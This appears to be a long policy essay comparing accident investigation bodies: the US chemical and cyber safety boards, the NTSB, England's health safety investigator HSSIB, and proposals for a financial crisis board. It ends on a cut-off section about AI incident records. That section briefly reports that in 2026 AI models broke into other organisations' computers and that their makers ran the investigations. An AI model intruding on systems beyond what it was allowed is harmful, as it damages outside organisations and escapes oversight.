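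The board published three reports. The first examined a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that a huge number of organisations were using. The second covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that had broken into large companies with fairly simple tricks. The third, in March 2024, dealt with Chinese hackers who had stolen American officials' emails through Microsoft's systems. The board found that the break-in was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. In response, Microsoft's chief executive told all his employees to "Do Security" if it conflicted with another priority.

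In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) cites Microsoft's memo to staff about the board's criticism as proof of the board's worth. He led the team that drafted the executive order establishing the board and later sat on it, so he is hardly neutral, and a memo does not make software safer. Still, few companies of Microsoft's size have answered a board's criticism so publicly.

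In 2024 the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone networks. Immediately after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. Four senators later wrote that this had "effectively terminated" the investigation and deprived the public of a full account of how the hackers got in (the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025)). The board still formally existed because Trump left Biden's order in force, but he had appointed no new members by September 2025.

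Critics had seen the danger. In February 2024, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, from a research group at the Atlantic Council, urged Congress to write the board into law so that it could better withstand politics. It also listed several other faults:

- The CSRB could not force anyone to give it evidence.
- It chose its cases in private, by unpublished criteria, and never investigated the SolarWinds attack that had led to its creation.
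- No agency had to answer its recommendations.
- Members from industry could have a stake in the outcome, and some stepped aside from the Microsoft review for that reason.

The board also belonged to the same department as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies deal with attacks. In the protest *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members*, Bellovin (2025), a computer scientist who had served on two of the department's other committees, compared this to putting the NTSB inside the FAA.

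During the Salt Typhoon investigation, the arrangement caused a kind of trouble the NTSB seldom has. Hacked companies worried that whatever they told CISA while fighting off the attack would reach the board. Greene, then at CISA, spent a good deal of time assuring them that it would not. He now thinks a board should wait until an attack is over before it starts work. The dismissals stopped the investigation but did not fix its problems.

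Because the board was part-time and had only a few full-time employees, it also lost most of what it had learned about running an investigation when its members left. Greene would give the staff permanent work between cases, such as tracking recommendations, as the NTSB does.

### The NTSB and the power to fire

The NTSB has a much firmer legal footing and hundreds of staff, but the White House removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026.

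By law, a president may remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. CSB members have the same protection (Mondaq, *Presidents FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*). On June 29, 2026, in a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "reshapes our government" (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*).

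The ruling probably leaves the boards' protections with little force. A lawyer could still argue that an investigation board is different because it cannot punish anyone, and so exercises less of the president's power than the trade commission does.

Then Michael Graham, Brown's successor as vice chairman, announced that he would retire on October 2. The Senate had confirmed him for another term three months earlier, and he gave no reason for the timing. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, noted that his retirement would leave the Board with three members unless someone new arrived first. The Board needs at least three members to carry out its duties, so any further departure would stop its work.

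The removals have not obviously made the NTSB more timid. In January 2026, eight months after losing Brown, the board began its probable cause for the Reagan National collision with a decision by the FAA, part of the president's own administration. But timidity would be hard to detect. Members who feared for their jobs might move a sentence about the FAA from the probable cause to the contributing factors, and outsiders could easily mistake that for an honest judgement. Anyone who suspected this could compare the report with the evidence in the docket.

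### The case for presidential control

The White House also objects to the CSB on principle. Its budget office told Sherwood that the CSB is "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the president's right to oversee the executive branch. Voters can remove a president who neglects safety, but not a board member. They will also blame the president if a board wastes money or investigates the wrong accidents, so the president ought to be able to intervene.

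This argument is strongest for agencies that can fine people or write rules. The CSB can demand evidence and require companies to report accidents, but it mostly publishes findings that others may ignore. Its independence mainly stops the president from changing those findings, some of which concern the president's own departments. Elected politicians also have other ways to control a board. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and Congress sets its budget every year.

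The Supreme Court's ruling came four weeks after the budget office's statement and resolves much of the office's complaint. If the president can dismiss the CSB's members at will, he can oversee the board without abolishing it. The office's argument also doesn't justify leaving seats empty, because a president who wanted the CSB to answer to him could have nominated three of its five members.

### What outlasts a closure

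Published reports survive because anyone can copy them, but rules and standards survive best because other organisations maintain them. The CSB found 46 rules and standards still in effect, none of which would have lapsed automatically if the board had closed.

The CSRB has left something similar behind. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted requirements to combat SIM swapping, a fraud in which criminals take over a victim's phone number. Its chair said the commission was doing exactly what the CSRB had recommended. Those requirements do not depend on the CSRB's continued existence. But a regulator can weaken a rule later, and a closed board cannot object the way the CSB did in May 2026.

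If Congress cut off the CSB's money but left its statute alone, follow-up on its recommendations would stop immediately. EPA and the Secretary of Labor would still have a legal duty to answer them, but nobody would be there to judge the answers. Companies would feel even less pressure, because no other agency has the job of publicly criticising those that ignore the board, as the CSB did with Didion Milling. Companies would have nowhere to send the accident reports that the CSB has required since 2020, so the first reliable national count of serious chemical releases would end only a few years after it began.

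Expertise would be lost more gradually, as investigators found other jobs. A later Congress could fund new investigators, but they would have to learn which documents to demand and which excuses their predecessors had already heard. Kletz described the same kind of forgetting at ICI as the company's staff left.

The unfinished investigations would be the hardest thing to replace. Witnesses forget, companies clear wreckage, and computers overwrite their logs. A new board could still read the CSB's report on Texas City in ten years, but it could not go back and interview the Longview mill workers in the week after the tank failed.

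### Statutes, terms and money

Comparing the CSB with the CSRB gives a rough idea of how much a statute helps. Under the same president, Congress rejected five requests to close the CSB, which it had created by statute, and was still working on the sixth budget in November 2026, while the CSRB, which depended on an executive order, lost all its members at once, without a vote. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of a statute, because the CSB was also much older and had support from industry, unions and politicians with chemical plants in their states. But the statute gave those supporters time to organise and a vote to influence. A bill introduced in 2026 would give a board for cyber and AI incidents the same advantage.

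Fixed terms now protect much less than they did before June 2026. They also create scheduled vacancies, which a president can leave unfilled. NTSB members may stay after their terms end until a successor takes over. Extending that rule to the CSB would cost nothing and, if Owens and Johnson were willing to stay, would remove the threat of an empty board in February 2027. Congress could also let senior staff publish a finished report when a board lacks a quorum, though the most contentious cases would lose the authority of a public vote. NTSB officials already approve most of that agency's reports on the members' behalf.

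Funding the CSB from outside the annual budget would end the yearly fight over whether it should exist. Congress could charge chemical companies a small fee, much as it makes large banks pay for the Office of Financial Research. That office still lost staff under the first Trump administration, because the people in charge wanted it smaller. A fee would also give companies a new grievance against the board, and perhaps a say in what it costs.

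A narrower change would be to set aside enough money at the start of each major investigation to finish it. Congress could still close the board, but the investigators in Longview would have known from the first day that they could complete their report, as long as enough board members remained to approve it.

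## What happened when England created an investigation body for health care?

Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) used to investigate nearly all of their own serious mistakes. They carried out about 20,000 investigations a year, of inconsistent quality, according to the government's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment*. A hospital that blames its own management for a death gives evidence to the family's lawyers, so it has good reason to blame one nurse instead. Even an honest report rarely helps patients elsewhere if nobody outside the hospital reads it.

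Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, thought airlines were much better at this. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he recalled the scandal at Mid Staffordshire, where hospital care was so poor that it led to a public inquiry. He said something will always go wrong at some hospital, but at Mid Staffordshire the failures went on for four years before anyone acted.

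### From a journal article to an Act of Parliament

In 2014 the safety researchers Carl Macrae and Charles Vincent argued in the Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine that the NHS needed a permanent, independent investigator like those in aviation and other dangerous industries. The NHS already had regulators and occasional public inquiries, but nobody whose job was to work out why similar failures kept happening in different hospitals. A House of Commons committee chaired by the Conservative MP Bernard Jenkin recommended such a body in 2015, and Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, agreed to create one.

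The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) began work in 2017. Its first chief investigator, Keith Conradi, had run the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), Britain's equivalent of the NTSB. Ministers set HSIB up to investigate as many as 30 serious incidents a year, according to the government's 2018 response to a parliamentary committee. That was about one for every 670 local investigations.

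HSIB had little legal independence. HSSIB's *HSIB legacy* says that HSIB belonged first to the Trust Development Authority, then to NHS Improvement and finally to NHS England, which ran much of the service that HSIB was investigating. HSIB also lacked the legal powers to make people cooperate and to protect what they said.

Ministers published a draft bill to fix this in September 2017, but Parliament did not legislate until the Health and Care Act 2022. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced HSIB on October 1, 2023. It is legally separate from the NHS and can also investigate private health care. Like the AAIB, it looks for causes and does not assign blame.

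### The safe space

HSSIB needs people to admit things that could end their careers. Hunt gave the example of a surgeon whose patient has died and who tells an investigator he was tired that morning and should have gone to bed earlier. HSSIB could use this to recommend ways to stop tired surgeons from operating. If the surgeon told a regulator, Hunt said, the hospital might simply fire him.

The 2022 Act therefore stops HSSIB from passing on most of what it learns from its investigations. HSSIB also promises not to name the people or organisations involved. But Rosie Benneyworth, its interim chief executive, told the Health and Social Care Committee that she can release evidence of a crime or a significant breach of regulations, though she sets a very high bar for doing so. A court can also order disclosure after weighing the benefits against the damage to investigations. So a surgeon who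 talks to HSSIB doesn't have quite the "complete freedom" to speak that Hunt described, but he has more protection than a mechanic who talks to the NTSB.

British courts have taken this kind of protection seriously. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, killing 11 people, and the police went to the High Court to get the AAIB's evidence. The court ordered the AAIB to hand over film from the cockpit but refused to release what the pilot had told investigators. Macrae told MPs that the judges feared people would become less willing to talk to the AAIB.

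A bereaved family may object to the safe space. Even if HSSIB found out exactly why their daughter died, the law would stop its investigators from telling them who had said what. Action against Medical Accidents, a charity for harmed patients, opposed the safe space for this reason while ministers were drafting the law. The objection is hard to dismiss, because the NHS has often hidden mistakes from families.

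Supporters reply that HSSIB publishes its conclusions and that families can still ask the hospital for medical records and an explanation. Since 2014 hospitals have had a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients and families when something has gone wrong. Patients use the safe space too, and Benneyworth said some worry about how a hospital will treat them if its staff know they have talked.

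The weak point in this reply is the duty of candour. Hunt, who introduced the duty, said that hospital lawyers routinely advise hospitals to say nothing in case the family sues. The hospital can therefore tell a family nothing, while HSSIB gives them an anonymous report. But removing the safe space would not make the hospital more honest, and HSSIB would probably hear less of the truth too.

The safe space covers only a small number of national investigations. If it covered every local investigation, families would lose the main inquiry into their relative's death, and hospitals would control what was kept secret. Ministers considered something close to this. HSJ's *HSIB chief rejects plan for trusts to investigate themselves* reports that Conradi rejected a plan to let NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, use HSIB's powers to investigate themselves. The health department decided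 not to give local NHS organisations the same legal protection, according to HSJ's *Hunt rows back plans for extending investigation 'safe space'*.

### A torn artery

One of HSIB's early investigations began with a fit 54-year-old man who had chest pain while exercising. An ambulance brought him to an emergency department, and doctors took four hours to discover that the inner wall of his aorta, the body's main artery, had torn. He died on the way to a specialist hospital.

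This condition, called aortic dissection, can kill within hours unless surgeons repair the tear. Emergency doctors rarely see it and can easily mistake it for something more common, especially if the patient looks well, and they need a scan to be sure. HSIB asked why emergency departments in general miss the condition, whereas a local investigation might have asked why these doctors took so long. In January 2020, HSIB recommended that the national professional bodies for emergency doctors and radiologists write joint guidance on diagnosing it, which they published in 2021.

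Benneyworth told MPs that the recommendation "has been shown to be saving 300 lives a year." Jenkin said in a Commons debate that it had led to 300 more people receiving lifesaving treatment (Hansard, *Patient Safety Review*, 2026), which is a smaller claim because some patients die despite surgery. Other people were also trying to improve diagnosis, so HSIB may not deserve all the credit, but even a tenth of the improvement would be an excellent result for one report.

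HSIB achieved this before it had any of the powers in the 2022 Act. The professional bodies wanted to help, and doctors had good reason to follow the advice, which was to consider one more diagnosis. Most recommendations require changes that are more expensive or less welcome.

### What fifty people can do

HSSIB has about 50 staff and costs £6.3 million a year. Benneyworth said it had made 37 recommendations in its investigations by the end of March 2026, while Jenkin counted 56 by early July. On either count it makes one or two a month, all of them to national organisations such as the health department or NHS England.

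Jenkin gave several examples of HSSIB's recommendations. After a boy died of a treatable cancer, HSSIB recommended a national framework for translation and interpreting, so that parents who do not read English can understand letters about their children's appointments. It also recommended a protocol to stop ambulance crews from wasting time at prisons, and guidance for emergency departments on babies who may have been deliberately injured. Benneyworth added that the National Guardian's Office, which supports NHS staff who raise concerns, had acted on a recommendation about temporary workers. HSSIB had found that racism and discrimination were discouraging these workers from speaking up.

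These changes are sensible, but nearly all are to national documents. The translation framework helps a family only if their hospital uses it. Hunt called HSSIB's results "mixed" and said some early reports were woolly. He thought its investigations had since become good, but that often very little happened afterwards because hospitals are busy with other things.

HSSIB's best claim to value for money is that its investigations cost far less than public inquiries. Jenkin said it had completed eight investigations into mental health care and suicide since 2023 for a total of £850,000, or about £106,000 each. The Lampard inquiry into mental health deaths in Essex will cost more than £5 million, by his figures, and the Ockenden inquiry into maternity care cost £14 million. These inquiries also examine individual deaths in detail, which HSSIB mostly does not, so the comparison somewhat overstates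 HSSIB's value. But HSSIB keeps its team together from one case to the next, unlike a temporary inquiry.

A permanent investigator can make public inquiries unnecessary, as has happened on Britain's railways. Jenkin pointed out that the inquiry into the 1999 Paddington crash led to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, and that Britain has not held a public inquiry into a rail crash since. In health care, however, ministers have continued to set up inquiries since HSSIB opened.

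### The maternity investigations

HSIB also ran a much larger programme that investigated individual cases of death and serious injury during childbirth. In January 2022 the health secretary, Sajid Javid, announced that a separate health authority would take it over, according to the law firm Leigh Day. The programme instead moved in October 2023 to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries in England.

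Penny Dash, who chairs NHS England, later wrote that HSSIB could not keep the programme because the 2022 Act made no provision for it. Jenkin said this was wrong. He said the maternity investigations had begun without a safe space, so families could use the evidence in court, whereas HSSIB's investigations do have a safe space. HSSIB has investigated maternity care under its own rules since 2023.

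The maternity programme is therefore close to what critics of the safe space wanted, with an investigation for each family and evidence they can use. Yet Jenkin told the Commons that a review under Baroness Amos had found that families did not trust the programme, and that it was neither consistent nor effective at identifying lessons. Families may distrust it for reasons unrelated to secrecy or the CQC, but neither openness alone nor putting the investigators inside a regulator has earned their trust.

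### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

In July 2025, less than two years after HSSIB opened, Dash published a review of six patient safety organisations for the health department. She found that too many bodies were giving the NHS too much advice. Ministers later said that about 40 public bodies had a formal role in quality and safety, and that patients had more than 70 ways to complain or comment. Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into a separate unit of the CQC. The government agreed and included the merger in the Health Bill it introduced in May 2026.

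Part of Dash's argument was that the CQC looks at hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries every day, so it can notice a worrying pattern and ask expert investigators to look into it. The health minister Karin Smyth added that HSSIB was too isolated to have enough effect, according to *Clause 59* (2026), TheyWorkForYou's record of the committee debate on the merger. A regulator with its own investigators might also act faster on their findings.

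Dash also thought HSSIB was choosing the wrong subjects. It had reported on "corridor care", in which hospitals treat patients in corridors because the wards are full. She said everyone in the NHS already knew about that problem and many people were working on it. She wanted HSSIB to study specific failures, such as why surgeons still sometimes leave swabs inside patients. Jenkin replied that Parliament had always intended HSSIB to look at the whole system.

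Dash has a point, because another report on overcrowding adds little to what people know. But an investigator that kept to narrow subjects such as swabs would have the same fault that Galison found in crash reports, which tend to settle on one small cause. Under her plan, a board that included the heads of the CQC and the NHS would also have had a say in what to investigate and recommend, though theirs are the decisions an investigator most needs to be free to question.

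Opponents mainly objected that the merger would damage the safe space. Hunt imagined a midwife telling investigators about a broken rule in her maternity unit. The CQC can shut the unit down, and it might have a legal duty to use what she said. One part of the CQC could end up in court trying to get information from another. Even if the law prevented this, the midwife might not believe it. Benneyworth thought an email from a CQC address would be enough to change a conversation.

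The CQC itself worried that the merger with HSSIB could create a conflict of interest. In evidence quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, it said it had not yet established whether any workable arrangement could "completely resolve this conflict." It also feared that it would hold information about dangers to patients and be unable to act on it, which would be hard to explain to the public after a death.

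Ministers answered that the bill would keep the test for disclosure as strict as before. A "responsible person" would decide whether to release anything, and the minister Preet Kaur Gill told the Commons that this would probably be the CQC's chief executive. That probably didn't reassure many midwives, because the person protecting their confidential information would also have been in charge of the inspectors.

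Gill also said that the investigators would be free to criticise the CQC, which would have to reply. Benneyworth had told the bill committee that criticising the CQC would be very difficult from inside it. An investigator might do it once, but would then have to go on working for the people they had criticised. The CQC was also poorly placed to take on the job, as in May 2026 it had neither a permanent chair nor a permanent chief executive.

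The government's best argument for the merger was that recommendations were not leading to action, but the merger was a strange way to fix this. HSSIB addresses most of its recommendations to ministers and national NHS bodies, and the CQC cannot give orders to ministers. Jenkin suggested keeping HSSIB separate and making the CQC responsible for seeing that recommendations were carried out. That would have kept most of the merger's benefit without asking anyone to confide in a regulator.

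Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported that ministers dropped the merger in October 2026, while the House of Lords was considering the bill. On October 22 the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), to say that the proposals now preserved HSSIB's legal status. HSSIB therefore remains a separate body under the 2022 Act, with its safe space intact.

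The episode may still have done some harm. The government's equality assessment of the merger, also titled *Health Bill* (2026), had warned that staff might leave and that HSSIB might start fewer investigations before the move. After more than a year under threat of abolition by the health department, HSSIB may also be more reluctant to criticise the department.

### What did not transfer from aviation

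England copied the AAIB's independence and its protection for witnesses fairly closely, but other parts of the aviation system were much harder to copy. Air accidents are rare enough for the NTSB to investigate every one in the United States. Dash put the number of local NHS investigations at around 3,000 a year in 2026, far below the earlier 20,000 but still too many for HSSIB's 50 people. HSSIB has to choose a few subjects and hope they represent the rest, and hospitals still investigate nearly everything else themselves.

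Hunt overstated how quickly aviation acts when he told MPs that airlines around the world would instantly change a screw in a jumbo jet's engine if the AAIB called for a different one. The history of cockpit cameras shows that the industry can be slower, and when airlines do change a part quickly, it is often because an airworthiness directive requires it. A regulator can also order hospitals to fix a machine that many of them use. But no directive can make every emergency department think of a torn aorta. Each department has different staff, computers and habits, so each has to work out for itself how to use the advice.

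Hospitals also receive advice from far more organisations than airlines do. Macrae once counted 126 with some regulatory influence over a hospital or other NHS provider, and Dash put the number at 150 or 160. Public inquiries alone have produced some 1,400 recommendations over 30 years. HSSIB's 56 are a small addition, so abolishing it would have done little to reduce the total. But a hospital manager with hundreds of other recommendations may never get to HSSIB's.

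Hunt proposed a legal deadline of six months for the NHS to say whether it would carry out a recommendation from a public inquiry or a parliamentary committee and, if so, who would do it and by when. The American transport secretary already has to give the NTSB much the same answer within 90 days. Hunt's deadline would work better if somebody also checked whether hospitals had done what the NHS promised. HSSIB could do that for its own recommendations if it had more staff.

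## Why did finance not get an accident board after 2008?

England had a working investigation body for its hospitals about three years after a journal article proposed one. A similar proposal for finance came in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, but finance still has no such body.

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, proposed a "Capital Markets Safety Board" in *Hedge Funds, Systemic Risk, and the Financial Crisis of 2007–2008* (2008), his testimony to a House committee. The board would be modelled on the NTSB. Its accountants, lawyers and financial engineers would study every failed financial institution, publish their findings and recommend how to prevent similar failures. Lo disclosed to the committee that he also worked for a company that managed hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for the wealthy.

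### What Lo wanted to copy

Lo's example of a useful investigation was the NTSB's inquiry into the crash of USAir Flight 405 in 1992. The crew took off about 35 minutes after ground staff had de-iced the plane. By then ice had formed on the wings again, and 27 people died. The NTSB blamed the crew's decision to take off, but also blamed the airline industry and the FAA for not giving crews procedures that allowed for such delays. Airlines now de-ice planes just before takeoff.

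Lo contrasted this with the government's 1999 report on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had nearly collapsed the year before. Several agencies wrote the report, none of them was in charge, and their staff did not regularly investigate such failures together. Lo expected a permanent team to notice patterns from one case to the next. He also admired how the NTSB briefed the press up to twice a day at a crash site, and thought officials' inconsistent statements in autumn 2008 might have made the panic worse.

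Lo returned to the idea in a longer study with Eric Fielding, an NTSB official, and Jian Helen Yang, a researcher at MIT. *The National Transportation Safety Board* (Fielding, Lo and Yang, 2011) recommended the Board as a model because it has no regulatory power, calls on outside experts and lets interested parties take part in its investigations. Borrowing experts would be especially useful in finance because, as Lo had admitted, a government board would struggle to match Wall Street's pay. But the study went too far in crediting the NTSB with "definitive analyses of even the most complex accidents", since American and French investigators could not agree on why an ATR-72 crashed at Roselawn.

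Lo's board would also have gone beyond the NTSB's role by collecting confidential data from hedge funds and other lightly supervised firms and mapping the connections between them. Lo claimed that this map would have let the board forecast the effects of Lehman's collapse, and that the savings could have paid for the board for half a century. This is the weakest part of his case, because the NTSB explains crashes after they happen, and its record is therefore no evidence that a similar board could make such forecasts.

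Thomas Stanton came up with a similar plan before he heard of Lo's. He had testified to the Senate in 1989 about the weak oversight of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *Creating a Financial System Safety Board*, Stanton (2009) argued that regulators gradually come to see the world as the firms they regulate do, and that an agency with no regulatory power is less likely to. The Obama administration had proposed a council of regulators to watch for dangers to the whole financial system, but Stanton expected its members to avoid any subject that might embarrass one of them.

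### What Congress created instead

Lo's suggestions at a 2009 workshop included an equivalent of the NTSB "or National Weather Service", according to the National Research Council's *Technical Capabilities Necessary for Regulation of Systemic Financial Risk* (2010). Congress created a temporary body to explain the crisis, as an accident board would, and a permanent one to watch for another, as a weather service would.

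The temporary body was the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. It had ten members and the power to compel evidence, and over 18 months it interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings. As Lo (2012) points out in *Reading About the Financial Crisis*, the commission's final report, published in January 2011, presented three different conclusions. The Democrats' appointees backed the main report, and the Republicans' appointees split between two dissents. Congress had passed its main response to the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act, six months before the report came out.

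NTSB members sometimes dissent too, as Jim Burnett did after Flight 232, but the agency's staff keep pressing for its recommendations. The commission closed, and its staff found other work. Duke University's *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation*, a student research project, notes that financial crashes, oil spills and nuclear accidents almost always lead to one-off inquiries like this one.

The permanent body was the Office of Financial Research (OFR), which Dodd-Frank set up inside the Treasury. Some economists had campaigned for a "National Institute of Finance" to give regulators better data, and the OFR is close to what they wanted. It collects and standardises data, studies risks and supports the council of regulators, which Congress also created. It can require financial companies to supply data, and recently used this power to collect information on a large part of the market for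 repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other assets. The Treasury Department's *Office of Financial Research*, a budget document, says this made more than $5 trillion of repos visible to regulators, on top of the $7 trillion they could already see. Regulators got this full view of the repo market more than 15 years after the run on it during the crisis.

But the OFR does not investigate failures as a board does. It has no duty to interview a collapsed bank's executives, explain what went wrong and pursue recommendations until someone acts on them. Six years after Lehman's collapse, in Institutional Investor's *A Time for New Regulatory Thinking*, Lo called the OFR the closest thing to what he had proposed. But he doubted that an office inside the Treasury, reporting to a committee of regulators, could be as independent as the NTSB.

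The OFR has also shrunk. In August 2018 the first Trump administration told 40 of its staff they would lose their jobs, according to Competition Policy International's *Trump Administration Shrinks Finance Watchdog*. Feldberg writes in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that early versions of the July 2025 budget law would have abolished the office. The Treasury's budget gives it the equivalent of 72 full-time staff in fiscal 2026, down from 189 the year before. About $23.5 million of its $85.5 million budget for 2026 was for the one-off costs of shrinking, such as severance pay. The office has also closed a computing platform that was meant to let all the council's agencies work on data together.

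The cuts do not reduce the federal deficit, because large financial institutions fund the office through fees, as Government Executive (2026) reported. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill to give the OFR's director sole control of its budget and staffing, according to Congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026). The bill would stop the Treasury from cutting the office against its director's wishes, but the president could still nominate a director who wanted to cut it, subject to the Senate's approval.

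Lo offered an explanation for the lack of a board in a television interview with Solman, *Evaluating and Preventing a Massive Financial Crisis*. Nobody benefits from a plane crash, he said, but some hedge funds and mortgage brokers had made money from the crisis and were happy with how it turned out. He added that regulators who had been too lenient had reason to avoid an inquiry that might undermine their authority. The point about regulators is more convincing, since they helped to design the reforms. A less cynical explanation is that Congress was trying to stop more banks from failing, and a new board would have taken years to publish anything useful.

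### Where is the wreckage?

Lo's 2012 review of 21 books about the crisis helps explain why finance is harder to investigate than aviation. He found no agreement among them on what had caused the crisis, or even on when it began. It might have started when American house prices peaked in 2006, when lending dried up in 2007, or when Lehman failed in 2008.

A plane crash usually involves a few people and a machine that engineers understand. The head of an investment bank works from news reports, emails and vague impressions, some of them false, and acts through subordinates who may misunderstand him. Because he has no flight recorder, an investigator deciding whether Lehman failed because of "pilot error" would have to reconstruct what its executives knew and believed, and have some idea of how they should have run the bank.

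Even simple facts were hard to establish. In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) official who had helped to draft the agency's original rule on investment banks' borrowing, wrote that a 2004 change to it had let the banks borrow far more. The New York Times repeated the claim and reported that Bear Stearns had reached $33 of debt for every dollar of its own money. Several prominent economists also repeated the claim about the rule. In April 2009 an SEC official, Erik Sirri, explained that the change had not removed any limit on borrowing. The SEC was defending itself, but GAO, the congressional audit office, found that three of the four banks it had studied were more indebted in 1998 than in 2006. This evidence does not prove that the new rule had no effect, but it does rule out the popular story that the SEC had lifted a limit of 12 to 1 and the banks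 had promptly gone to 33 to 1.

I think this would be a good argument for a board even if nobody could ever settle the causes of the crisis.

The banks' debts were in their public accounts all along, so an investigator with a public docket could have corrected the error within months, before it reached the textbooks.

A financial board's lessons could go out of date faster than the NTSB's, because financiers read reports and change what they do, while ice forms on a wing in the same way whatever the NTSB publishes. Stanton warned in 1989 that stricter rules for savings banks would push mortgages towards Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had weaker rules, and he says this happened. A financial board's briefings could also do harm. If investigators announced on the second day that a failed bank had held too many of a certain kind of bond, depositors might rush to withdraw their money from every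 other bank that held them.

Secrecy would be another difficulty, because hedge funds keep their strategies secret to protect them. Lo warned that some would close or move abroad if they had to reveal their strategies, and suggested that regulators collect coded or combined figures from the funds' brokers instead. That would work for monitoring the system, but a report on a failed fund would have to include what it had bought, although disclosure does less damage once a fund has failed.

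A finance board would find it harder than the NTSB does to keep its investigations separate from court cases. Congress could bar the board's reports from damages suits, as it did with the NTSB's, but bankers might still refuse to talk if they feared prosecution. The public may also want punishment more than explanation. City Journal's *Investigate the Bank Failures* complained that no chief executive, board member, auditor or regulator went to jail after 2008.

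Lo replied to such doubts that a crisis does have something like the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He thought the more important question was why NASA launched the shuttle when some of its engineers knew about the seal. A board could ask the same kind of question about a bank without explaining the whole economy.

This is why Lo wanted to begin with individual firms. When a firm fails, investigators have a date, accounts and people to interview. Fielding and colleagues expected a practical definition of a "financial accident" to emerge after enough cases. Stanton objected that firms often fail for reasons unrelated to the wider system, and he would have left those cases to regulators. But it is hard to know which failures matter to the system before investigating them, and regulators may have contributed to the failure themselves.

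### The Silicon Valley Bank reviews

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve had supervised the bank, and within three days it promised to review that supervision, as Sweet, Rugaber and colleagues (2023) reported in *Federal Reserve promises a 'careful and thorough' review*.

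City Journal called internal reviews "toothless" and wanted a presidential commission like the one that investigated Challenger. The Fed's report, published on April 28, was better than that, and put much of the blame on the bank's managers but also faulted supervisors for finding problems late and acting on them slowly, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026). The Fed also released records it normally keeps confidential. But its staff had only seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes their work as limited in scope.

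Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, wanted an outside investigation. In October 2023 she said the internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). She later became the Fed's vice chair for supervision and hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences to conduct one.

Bowman had a stake in the review's findings because she had voted in 2019 to loosen the rules for large banks, and several government reviews had since cited that decision as a factor in SVB's failure. A February 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) raised the concern that the new review was meant to shift the blame. A June letter said Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the former Fed official who designed the looser rules. Starling's Stephen Scott promised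 "facts, not politics", as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

Bowman announced the initial findings in September 2026. Supervisors had known about the bank's main weaknesses for at least nine months before it failed but had not acted appropriately, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). She said the findings supported reforms she already wanted, according to Campbell's *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (2026).

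The 2023 and 2026 reviews agree that supervisors were too slow. The dispute is mainly over whether to blame the looser rules or the Fed's own culture. Both could be to blame, since supervisors may have become more hesitant when their superiors wanted lighter regulation. But the Fed chose the investigators both times, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much that choice affected the conclusions.

The Fed's inspector general, who has more independence than its ordinary staff, published another review in September 2023. American law already requires an inspector general to examine any bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum. Congress could build on this by giving the job to one permanent team outside all the bank regulators. The team would be much smaller than the board Lo proposed and would not have to explain a worldwide crisis. It could still have told Congress, before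 Bowman began to reorganise the Fed's supervision, whether the 2019 rules mattered. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that her reorganisation was under way by December 2026.

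## Who keeps the record of AI failures now?

When an AI model does something dangerous inside the company building it, outsiders may never learn that there is anything to examine. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, was public, even though the Federal Reserve chose who would examine its own part in it.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, under broader definitions, nearly does. Researchers and volunteers collect news reports of incidents, and a few laws require companies to report the worst ones to governments. But the companies hold most of the evidence, and in 2026 they ran the main investigations when their own models broke into other organisations' computers.

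### Collections built from the news

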